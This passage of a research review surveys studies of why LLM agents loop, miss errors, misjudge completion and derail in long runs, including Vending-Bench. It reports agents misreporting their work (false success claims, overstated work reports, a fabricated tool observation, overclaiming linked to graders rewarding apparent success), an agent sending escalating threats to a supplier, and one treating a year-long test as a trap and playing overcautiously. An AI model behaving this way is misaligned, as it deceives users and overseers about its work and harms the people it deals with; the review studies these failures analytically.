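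Agents may also copy the general pattern of their earlier turns. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Models gave particular weight to the matching position in their own previous responses, as if these were examples to imitate. Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B scored an average of 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six turns. GPT-4o-mini's average was 64.6 with its full history and 66.0 with the last six turns, though it did better on household tasks with the full history. The scores measure task performance, not looping, so they don't show that longer histories caused more loops.

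Shortening a history can therefore help or hurt, depending on what it removes. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues used summaries to reduce looping in agents that work through a command line. The loop rate fell from 13.7% to 9.6% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and from 26.7% to 24.5% for a smaller model, Klear-8B-SFT. Adjusting the temperature during the run lowered the rates to 8.2% and 22.9%. Summaries had the opposite effect on most models in Chen and colleagues' tests, but they may help when they remove a long stretch of repetitive text.

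The research note also reports that the agents' choices became more predictable tens or hundreds of turns before a loop began. This resembles a model's growing confidence as it repeats text, although here the change starts before any exact repetition.

### When nothing changes after a failure

Unlike a model looping in its own reasoning, which gets no new information from outside, an agent gets an observation after every action. A surprising observation can lead it to try something different. But many failed actions leave the environment unchanged. For example, an agent that rereads a file after a rejected edit sees the same text.

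*Probing an Embodied LLM* tested this with the Lockbox, a puzzle with four movable joints. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to discover these dependencies by trying the joints, and it wins if it moves the target joint within 20 steps. If it pushes a blocked joint, the state of the puzzle doesn't change.

In the first set of tests, OpenAI's o1 chose the joints and a robot arm moved them. The model solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it saw camera images or an exact description of the joints' positions, but it was slower with the description, reaching that rate after 15 steps compared with 11 for ordinary color images. The difference is surprising because o1 misjudged the result of its action only 5% of the time with the description, compared with about 22% with those images. Each kind of input had only ten trials,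 so the difference in speed could be chance.

The researchers then ran a simulation in which they sometimes told a GPT-4o agent the opposite of what its action had done. With accurate reports, the agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials and looped in about 80%. When 40% of the reports were false, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high, and the share of trials with loops was roughly 26% lower. With even more false reports, loops became more common again and success fell.

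The false reports probably helped by changing what the agent saw after a failed push, so that it tried something else. They can't have taught it how the joints depend on each other, but in a puzzle with four joints, a different action has a fair chance of being useful. If this explanation is right, noise in the observations acts much like a higher temperature. The experiment doesn't prove it, because the false reports may have raised the success rate in some other way and reduced the loops only as a side effect. Both models are also old and come from the same company. The experiment suggests that accurate feedback is not enough if the agent keeps responding to it with the same choice, though giving a coding agent false test results would clearly be a bad idea.

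### Repetition that reinforcement learning produces

Reinforcement learning could correct the errors that imitation leaves, since it rewards actions that work, but it can also make a model's reasoning more repetitive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on simple games and a shopping task in *RAGEN*. On several of the games, the models' performance improved at first and then collapsed.

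In one game, the model chooses between two options named Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time, so Dragon is better on average. Before training, the model discussed what the names might imply about the rewards. After 150 rounds, its responses were nearly identical, and it just said it would pick Dragon and picked it. Wang and colleagues call this collapse into fixed phrases the "Echo Trap".

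Unlike an agent stuck in a loop, the model here repeats itself across separate runs, and its choice is correct in this game. But training has narrowed the range of ideas the model considers, which could leave it with few alternatives when its usual choice fails.

The reward helps explain this. If it depends only on the result, it reinforces any reasoning that came before a success, even reasoning that didn't contribute to it. As the model's attempts at a task become more alike, so do their rewards, and comparing the rewards no longer shows which behavior was better. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the spread of rewards dropped sharply around step 40 of training, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented this collapse.

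Varied wording turned out to be an unreliable sign of health. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe "template collapse", in which a model writes many different-looking lines of reasoning that would fit almost any input. They separate two quantities with a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

Here X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z | X) is its variety when the input stays the same, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls toward zero. One way to detect this is to test whether the model's own probabilities identify which input produced a given piece of reasoning. With 64 inputs, random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

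Across training runs, Wang and colleagues' best measure of dependence on the input had a modest correlation of 0.39 with task success. More variety went with slightly worse results, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The researchers trace the collapse to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. These tasks teach the model little, while the parts of the training objective that keep its output varied and close to the original model's still apply at full strength. Filtering out those tasks raised the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, though the gains elsewhere were usually smaller and a few results got worse.

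An agent's input includes the latest error message. If the agent's reasoning hardly depends on its input, a failed call will do little to change its next action, even if its explanations sound varied. RAGEN-2 did not count repeated calls, so this link to looping is still a prediction.

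## Missed errors and the failure to change course

An agent that continues in the wrong direction may have missed the evidence of its error, or it may have seen the evidence and carried on anyway. Suppose the coding agent's shell command on `cart.py` has broken the shipping rule, and the next test run shows a shipping test failing. The agent might check only the discount test, see that it passes and report success. Or it might note that the shipping test fails, decide that the failure is unrelated to its edit, and still report success.

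### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for this difference in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task and exchange messages. All but seven of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on question-answering tasks. Anthropic's Claude read each trajectory in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. It had to identify the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, whether anything contradicted that error before the end, and what the agents did about it. Any step it cited had to exist in the trajectory, so that a reader could check the answer.

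In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was there by the time the agent made the error. The agents rarely used it:

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

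The 41 runs and the 19 runs together make up 88% of the runs with evidence. In one of the 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues illustrate a missed error with a run from outside their sample, set in a simulated software company. The agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find some code. It changes the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sends the question to a different colleague, and then spends 81 turns reporting that it is waiting for a reply. It does not react to either of the two observations that show what went wrong.

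By this count, agents miss evidence about twice as often as they dismiss it. But an agent that never mentions a piece of evidence may still have registered it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) proposes to distinguish missed evidence from dismissed evidence in a small grid world, by estimating what the model believes about its situation as well as recording what it does.

An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully removed the faulty belief, plan or stored fact. Typically, the agent in charge noticed a loop and wrote a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief behind the loop, so the loop came back in a different form. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs.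 In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have made the same error again.

These numbers are weaker evidence of how often agents recover than they seem. All the runs failed, and the form asked for an error that led to the failure, so Claude was very unlikely to record an error that the agents had completely repaired. The agents did repair other errors in these runs. In 11 runs, the step that Who&When's human annotators had marked as the decisive mistake came before the error Claude chose, and in most of these the agents had gone on to fix the marked mistake. To know how often agents use contrary evidence, we would need to read successful runs in the same way.

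Hindsight is also a problem, because an annotator who has read a failed run to the end knows which observation mattered, while the agent had to pick it out during the run. Nobody has yet measured how well Claude's readings agree with a person's on the same form. The closest check comes from the Who&When runs, where the error Claude marked was within one step of the human-marked mistake 59% of the time, though Claude and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions.

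Some runs also ended for reasons unrelated to the agents' judgment. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the run crashed. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these crashes with a plain text search, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's reading. In 21 of the 25, Who&When's label attributes the failure to an agent that had not made the rejected request, such as the web browser agent. About 16 of the 95 runs in the main sample ended with an answer the harness printed after a crash. An agent in one of those runs may have ignored the evidence up to the crash, but we can't know what it would have done next.

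### Errors without an error message

Agents can use evidence of a failure most easily when it is an error message. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each result fed into the next, and introduced five kinds of failure through the prompt, with 30 runs for each. When a tool visibly failed, the agent worked out the answer by hand and finished correctly every time. It never recovered when its context contained misleading material, when other agents' results conflicted, or when it had acted too early. In those cases, the error spread to every later stage. Making the agent retry did not help because the cause remained.

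Recovery from the tool failure fell from 100% to 70% when the prompt gave the agent a business role. Some of the failures behind the zero scores may come from the test rather than from poor monitoring, because the agent has no evidence that a number in its prompt is wrong if nothing contradicts it.

In everyday use, people seem to complain most often about errors that produce no message. For *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read issue reports from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They kept 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles the response badly. The largest group was 108 silent errors, in which the agent seems to run normally but the result is wrong and nothing alerts the user. The rest were 71 crashes,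 34 visible error messages, 33 retry loops and 9 hangs.

In one silent error, Codex had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compressed the agent's context and left out the edits. The agent behaved as though it had just started, wrote a new plan and waited for the user. In another, it claimed to have started a web application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The harness had no record of these tool calls, and the user had never given the agent access to the tools.

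The Java agent had lost the evidence of its earlier work from its context, though it could have checked the files. The agent in the web application case made up an observation rather than misreading a real one. A user would need the tool log or the changed files to notice either problem. Unnoticed errors don't become issue reports, so the study can't be used to estimate how common silent errors are among all runs, and it probably undercounts them relative to crashes.

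Whether an agent can notice an error depends partly on the harness. When a model sent a tool an argument that the harness couldn't handle, LangChain crashed in 11 of its 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model, which could then try again, but 13 of its 29 cases turned into retry loops. In one of these, which is almost the same as the `cart.py` problem, the agent keeps rereading the file and sending edits that don't match it until it reaches the limit or the user closes the session.

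### When the planned route is closed

An agent can understand an error message and still not know what to do instead. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests this by blocking the solution an agent had planned while leaving another available. The benchmark has 830 questions about databases, and the agent uses a search tool to find functions among the 4,450 provided. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions. For example, to find which singers are older than average, an agent might call one function that returns the names directly, or use two others to compute the average age and then list the singers above it.

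When the agent calls its first function toward a solution, the benchmark disables it and returns a message like "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." The other route still works, so an agent that adapted perfectly would lose nothing except a few turns. All five of the large models in the main test lost more than a third of their accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, nothing disabled | Accuracy, first function disabled | Relative drop |
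|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

Larger models in the Llama and Qwen families were generally more accurate, but they were no more robust when the benchmark disabled a function. Because some of the questions were ambiguous, the researchers also added clarifying hints for two of the models. Even with the hints, those two models' accuracy fell by about a third when a function was disabled.

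These agents more often failed to find the alternative than found it and didn't use it. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. When Qwen 2.5 was given only the three relevant functions and didn't need to search, disabling one lowered its performance very little. Part of the drop may therefore come from the backup being harder to find, rather than from difficulty abandoning a plan.

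The agents also faced problems with no working route. Llama 3.3 was fairly willing to give up, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying and failed to recognize that the functions could not solve the problem. All of these models date from around 2024, and none is a reasoning model, so the size of the drop is out of date. The design is still useful because we know that each blocked task has a solution.

### Finding something else to try

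*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on tasks in which the agent has to discover the rules for itself. In one of the four environments, the agent has to turn on every light in a network. Switching one light may also change others, according to hidden logical rules that stay fixed for the whole run. After each action the agent sees which lights are on but gets no explanation of why they changed.

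Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best among the models on this task, succeeding in 44% of runs, compared with 82% for people. In another environment, about running a power grid, Gemini averaged 30% and people 25%. The strongest models solved nearly everything when they were told the rules of the lights, but they often could not work out the rules from their own attempts.

Xu and colleagues then read 47 of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's failed runs by hand. A run could have several problems, so the counts add up to more than 47:

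| Problem | Runs |
|---|---|
| Limited exploration: the agent settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives | 38 |
| Memory: the agent had found the relevant evidence but did not retrieve or prioritize it later | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback | 13 |
| Poor planning | 2 |

Only about a quarter of these failures show what people usually mean by an agent ignoring feedback. Far more often, the agent took a valid but uninformative action, so the feedback didn't show it what was wrong. Extra turns helped little, and for most models the success rate leveled off after an early period of exploration.

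The memory failures stem partly from how the researchers ran the test. The standard prompt kept earlier actions and their results but dropped the model's earlier reasoning. If Gemini had partly worked out a rule at step 20, it would have had to work it out again from the raw results at step 60.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports the same early commitment in a simpler setting. When asked to find the highest point of a hidden curve, models often found a small peak and then spent most of their remaining attempts near it. Simple programs that divide their attempts between searching widely and refining the best result beat the models on every task in the study. The close analysis of individual runs used Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, so its findings may not apply to stronger models.

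Deciding by hand whether an agent explored enough takes a lot of judgment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, replace that judgment with a calculation based only on the agent's actions. Their agent moves around a grid and sees which neighboring cells it can enter, but it learns what a cell contains only by going there. Some cells hold tasks, and most tasks require completing others first. The tasks have meaningless codes for names, so knowledge from training can't help. A task is ready when the agent has found it and met its requirements.

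At each step, the situation determines which cells are worth heading for. Exploring means entering new cells, and exploiting means going to a task that is ready:

| Situation | Target cells | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells | Explore |
| The final goal is ready | The goal | Exploit |
| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain | The ready tasks | Exploit |
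| Other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain | Both | Either |

An action is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any target. This rule alone is too lenient when there are several targets, because an agent could walk back and forth forever between two of them and always be getting closer to one. Park and colleagues therefore keep a score for the steps since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

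S = c + e + n.

The term c counts the closed loops in the agent's path. It equals the number of different passages between cells that the agent has used, minus the number of different cells it has visited, plus 1. The term e increases by 1 each time the agent crosses a passage it has already crossed twice, and n increases by 1 each time it enters a cell it has already visited twice. When there are several targets, a step toward one of them is still an error if it raises S.

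Suppose the agent walks from cell A to B, back to A, and then to B again, all in known territory. It has used one passage and two cells, so c = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. No cell has more than two visits, so n = 0. But the agent has crossed the same passage three times, so e = 1. S therefore rises from 0 to 1, and the third crossing counts as an error. The return trip to A doesn't count as one, because even a sensible explorer sometimes has to come back from a dead end. The measure doesn't need a reference solution, and it allows for very different strategies.

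The exploration error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of steps at which exploring was required or allowed. The exploitation error rate is calculated the same way for exploiting. An error in the last row of the table counts toward both rates. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for almost all of the variation in success (R² = 0.947), while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006).

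Some of that contrast comes from the study's design. An agent that never finds the goal can't win, and it can keep its exploitation errors low by finding very little to exploit. Park and colleagues also warn that the rates depend on the path each agent happened to take, which makes them more useful for describing behavior than for ranking models. Still, their experiments with changed conditions support the contrast. Telling GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't write long reasoning, to prioritize exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%, while telling it to prioritize exploitation lowered the rate to 50%.

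A harness that kept an explicit record of the map and the tasks helped more. It raised GPT-4.1's success rate to 92.6% and cut its exploration error rate from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Much of the apparent reluctance to explore was therefore poor record-keeping, because an agent that has lost track of where it has been can't tell which places are new. The overlap between exploration and memory problems in Gemini's failed runs also fits this explanation.

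### Judging whether the task is done

The last chance to catch an error is when the agent decides that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term false success for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, allows a clear test of this because a program checks the database rather than relying on the agent's claim. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false success accounted for 75.8% of the failures in AppWorld. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% and were higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to be done after very little exploration.

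The usual safeguard is to have another language model read the trajectory and judge the result, but the same signs mislead the judge. In AppWorld, judges took long and complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. In a customer-service benchmark, confident wording swayed them.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on web tasks that the researchers had deliberately altered. Of the six agents that read pages as text, four declared the task complete in 99% to 100% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but their declarations were not clearly more reliable, since 55% and 58% of those runs had failed. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received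 a forged success message. It declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the status of the order.

If declaring completion is the only way to end a run, an agent that has nothing left to try may declare it just to stop, even if it hasn't judged the task complete. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) raises this possibility for agents in simulated physical environments, some of which reported success after making no progress. Other agents reached the goal but didn't report it. InternVL3.5-38B did this in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 4 episodes.

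*CodeActionBench* (2026) avoids some of the ambiguity by letting a robot-control agent end its attempt and state separately whether it succeeded. An independent program then checks the result. The agent using Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and the other two agents did so in 34.2% and 26.8%. These rates are well below those in the browser study. The option to stop and admit failure may partly explain the difference, but the tasks and models are too different to be sure. Some attempts ended before the agent made any claim, so its final judgment is missing.

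Coding agents' reports often claim more than the agent checked. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated success. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked. The tests did not check where the code was pushed.

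*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may encourage agents to overclaim because developers reward work that looks complete without reliably checking that it is. The study did not test this explanation, but it notes that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

An agent can also express its judgment as a probability, which shows how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those from a standard review afterward, although the difference was not always significant. This is surprising because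 the later estimates draw on more information. Perhaps work looks more convincing once it is finished. Models are also worse at correcting an error in their own output than the same error from a user, a gap known as the self-correction blind spot.

Asking the agents to look for bugs, rather than whether the work was correct, brought their estimates closest to their actual success rates. They may have found evidence they wouldn't otherwise have looked for. But the instruction may also have lowered every estimate, which would make an overconfident agent's average estimate more accurate even if it found no bugs.

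## Abandoned and derailed tasks in long runs

An agent that is getting nowhere can keep trying or give up, and either choice can be wrong. It may quit a task it could still finish, or use up its remaining steps on one it can't. In principle, it should keep going as long as

p × V > C,

where p is the chance that more work will finish the task, V is the value of finishing it and C is the expected cost of the extra work. V and C are often easy to estimate. The difficulty lies in p, which depends on what went wrong. When the edit to `cart.py` fails because of tabs, p is close to 1, since the fix takes a single call. When the agent has no permission to write to the file, p is close to 0. An agent that misdiagnoses an error is therefore likely to misjudge when to stop as well.

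If developers make an agent quicker to give up, it will abandon more tasks that it could have finished. Making it more persistent reduces the number of such tasks it abandons, but can also lead it to exceed the limits its users set.

### Giving agents a way to quit

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, measured both errors in simulated environments, including ALFWorld's household chores and BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid and handles objects. Normally, a run ended when the agent finished the task or reached 40 steps. The researchers added two ways to stop sooner. One was an exit option, where the prompt told the agent it could end the run itself. The other was a separate check, where the same model read the history after every step and answered yes or no to whether the run should end.

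They measured wasted effort by counting the steps after the agent last achieved a new subgoal:

redundant steps = total steps − step of the last new subgoal.

A successful run has no redundant steps, and a run that achieves no subgoal has nothing else. To measure the cost of quitting, they compared the share of subgoals the agent achieved with and without the exit:

lost progress = max(progress without exit − progress with exit, 0).

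Suppose a task has four subgoals, and the agent reaches the third at step 12 and quits at step 17. It has taken five redundant steps. If the same agent finishes the task when it isn't given the option to quit, the lost progress is 100% − 75% = 25 percentage points.

| Model and environment | Way to stop early | Success rate | Average steps | Lost progress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, ALFWorld | None | 76.1% | 19.0 | |
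| | Exit option | 61.2% | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| | Separate check | 70.2% | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| Mistral 24B, ALFWorld | None | 58.2% | 25.9 | |
| | Exit option | 31.3% | 17.4 | 26.0 |
| | Separate check | 57.5% | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BabyAI | None | 41.1% | 27.1 | |
| | Exit option | 41.1% | 25.6 | 10.5 |
| | Separate check | 16.1% | 6.6 | 30.5 |

The separate check shortened Mistral 24B's ALFWorld runs by five steps and lowered its success rate by less than one point. On BabyAI, the same kind of check ended Llama 3.1 8B's runs after 6.6 steps on average and eliminated more than half of its successes. Ending a run only when both the check and the agent signaled a stop usually preserved success better, but it often saved few steps, and Mistral 24B's BabyAI runs got slightly longer.

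Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger Mistral model may be more sensitive to an exit option than the smaller one. But they also gave the larger model a stricter instruction, telling it to exit without delay once further progress looked unlikely. The smaller model's instruction mentioned only a finished task as a reason to exit, so the wording may explain the difference.

The figures for lost progress are also somewhat too high, because they count only the tasks on which the agent did worse with an exit. When Llama 3.1 70B needed both signals to stop in ALFWorld, its average progress rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, but the measured loss was still 5.8 points.

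Quitting is more useful if another model can take over. In another ALFWorld test, Mistral 24B worked until the check stopped it, and Llama 3.1 70B used whatever remained of the 40 steps. The success rate was more than 10% higher than when Mistral worked alone. Llama finished about 15 of the tasks that Mistral had quit, including seven that Mistral had failed even with all 40 steps. Part of the gain reflects Llama's greater ability, but Llama had steps left to use only because the check stopped Mistral early.

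### Running a vending machine

An agent has little opportunity to get off track in forty steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents up to 2,000 messages to run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email and sets prices, while a second agent handles physical work such as stocking the machine and collecting cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from factors such as price, weather, day of the week and product variety.

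Each part of the job is simple, but a run typically uses around 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000, though it can keep notes on a scratchpad and in two databases. Its score is its final net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. The run ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Backlund and Petersson generally ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task did it once, in five hours.

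| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best run it tracked its stock and worked out that it sold more on weekends.

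### How the runs derailed

Most of the derailed runs began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. When the agent places an order, it gets an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it tells the second agent to stock the machine. The goods may not come until later in the day, so the second agent reports an error. The agent could recover by waiting for the delivery confirmation email or by checking the inventory again later.

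In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent instead concluded that the whole system had failed. It wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a nonexistent support team, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that the business had closed. But the simulation has no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued, and the agent reported it to the FBI as theft. When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, the agent replied that there was no business left to run, and eventually it sent only empty messages.

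By its own count, this agent still had 476 dollars, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Waiting would have cost it almost nothing. The continuing fee was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent interpreted it to fit its belief that the business had closed. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in failed multi-agent runs, where agents responded to trouble without correcting the original false belief.

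Other models reacted differently to the same kind of mistake:

- o3-mini spent a long time looking for someone who could solve the delivery problem. Later, it began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't execute, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.
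- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods came, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier a threat every day, and the deadlines shrank from thirty days to one second.

Sonnet gave up the business while it could still have made money, but kept working on the closure and the supposed crime. Haiku worked on the dispute instead of selling drinks, though it never gave up. These runs therefore don't clearly fit either of the two errors of stopping.

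Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run, though it took more than 800 messages. It had declared the business a failure and stopped doing anything useful. Much later, it began to write a story about itself in which it listlessly checked its inbox. It then noticed that a delivery email it had already seen was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again, and sales began.

### Whether a full context was to blame

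Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because they had too much text to handle. For each model, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled and o3-mini 34 days after. Haiku stopped 24 days before, and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

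That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, without which the same data give a correlation of 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that full memories caused the failures, because a model that does more on each simulated day fills its memory in fewer days and may also go wrong in fewer days.

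The gaps of 51 and 34 days are better evidence. Once the memory is full, the input stops getting longer, so growing length can't explain why Sonnet and o3-mini stopped selling weeks later. They may still have forgotten something important, because each new message then pushes out an old one. The agents could have guarded against this by taking notes, but Sonnet never read the long summaries it wrote every day.

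Another experiment makes forgetting a less likely explanation. Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. If forgetting had been its main problem, more memory should have helped. However, the experiment used a small model and five runs per setting. An agent can also make the delivery mistake while the supplier's email is still in its context.

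### What newer models do

Newer models did much better. According to the French news report *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in May 2025, and by the end of that year leading models could run a real vending machine at a profit.

Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, has since replaced the test with a harder one. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version simulates a full year and includes suppliers who cheat, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ranks first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

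Astra seems to have stayed in business in every run, although its average alone can't show this. The leaderboard gives a margin of ±$1,074 for that average, and a single run that ended near $500 would have made the margin at least three times as large.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about 63,000 dollars, roughly four times Astra's average. Since Astra seems to stay on task, much of that gap probably comes from business skill. Some other models' results also suggest that the score measures more than coherence. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, which surprised Andon Labs. Petersson (2026), in a talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, attributes the drop to Anthropic's decision to remove a part of the training meant to develop business skills. Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5, averaging 9,235 dollars in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*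 (2026).

Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in a year-long vending-machine test, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It identified the task as a test and recalled details from the original paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. Its low score came from excessive caution over the whole year, a very different problem from Sonnet's collapse.

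*MerchantBench* tests whether agents can run an online store for 365 simulated days. The effects of a decision often appear only later, so the agent has to follow individual orders and revisit its earlier choices. Across 48 runs with eight models, the best setup reached 27.3% of the average net assets of human participants. As with the vending machine, the final balance alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from losing track of the task. *AutoVend (2026)*, a newer vending benchmark, makes the same general point about final outcomes and also measures how performance changes over time.

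News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes Luna, a Claude-based agent that manages a store in San Francisco for Andon Labs. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the store opened in April, then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna did not act on the lateness for months. The lab then asked Luna to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and human staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

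Luna could apply the policy after finding it, but its recovery depended largely on the lab's request, which specified where to look and which employee to consider. Luna kept the store running throughout, so counting only collapsed runs would have missed the failure.

### Coding agents that finish early

Coding agents can also stop too soon because they misjudge how much work remains. A project that takes hours or days usually needs several sessions, and each new session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no knowledge of the previous shift.

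A summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists three common failures. An agent may try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. An agent in a later session may see how much already exists and declare the whole project finished. Agents also mark features as complete without testing them from start to finish. In an example from Cheesecake Labs' *Harness Engineering*, an agent sent a single request to a web service, got a success code and declared the integration finished.

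The agent in the later session has a harder job than one that has just done the work itself, because it has to infer from the files what the project was supposed to include, and missing code is harder to notice than existing code.

Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached its context limit, a behavior that *Scaling Managed Agents* refers to as "context anxiety". Despite the name, the agent could simply be treating the end of the context as the end of the job. That would make sense if the run had to stop there, but if the harness can compress the history or start a new session, the agent gives up work it still has room to do.

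According to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*, Sonnet 4.5 still tried to finish early after the harness had compressed its history, so Anthropic made the harness restart it with a fresh context.

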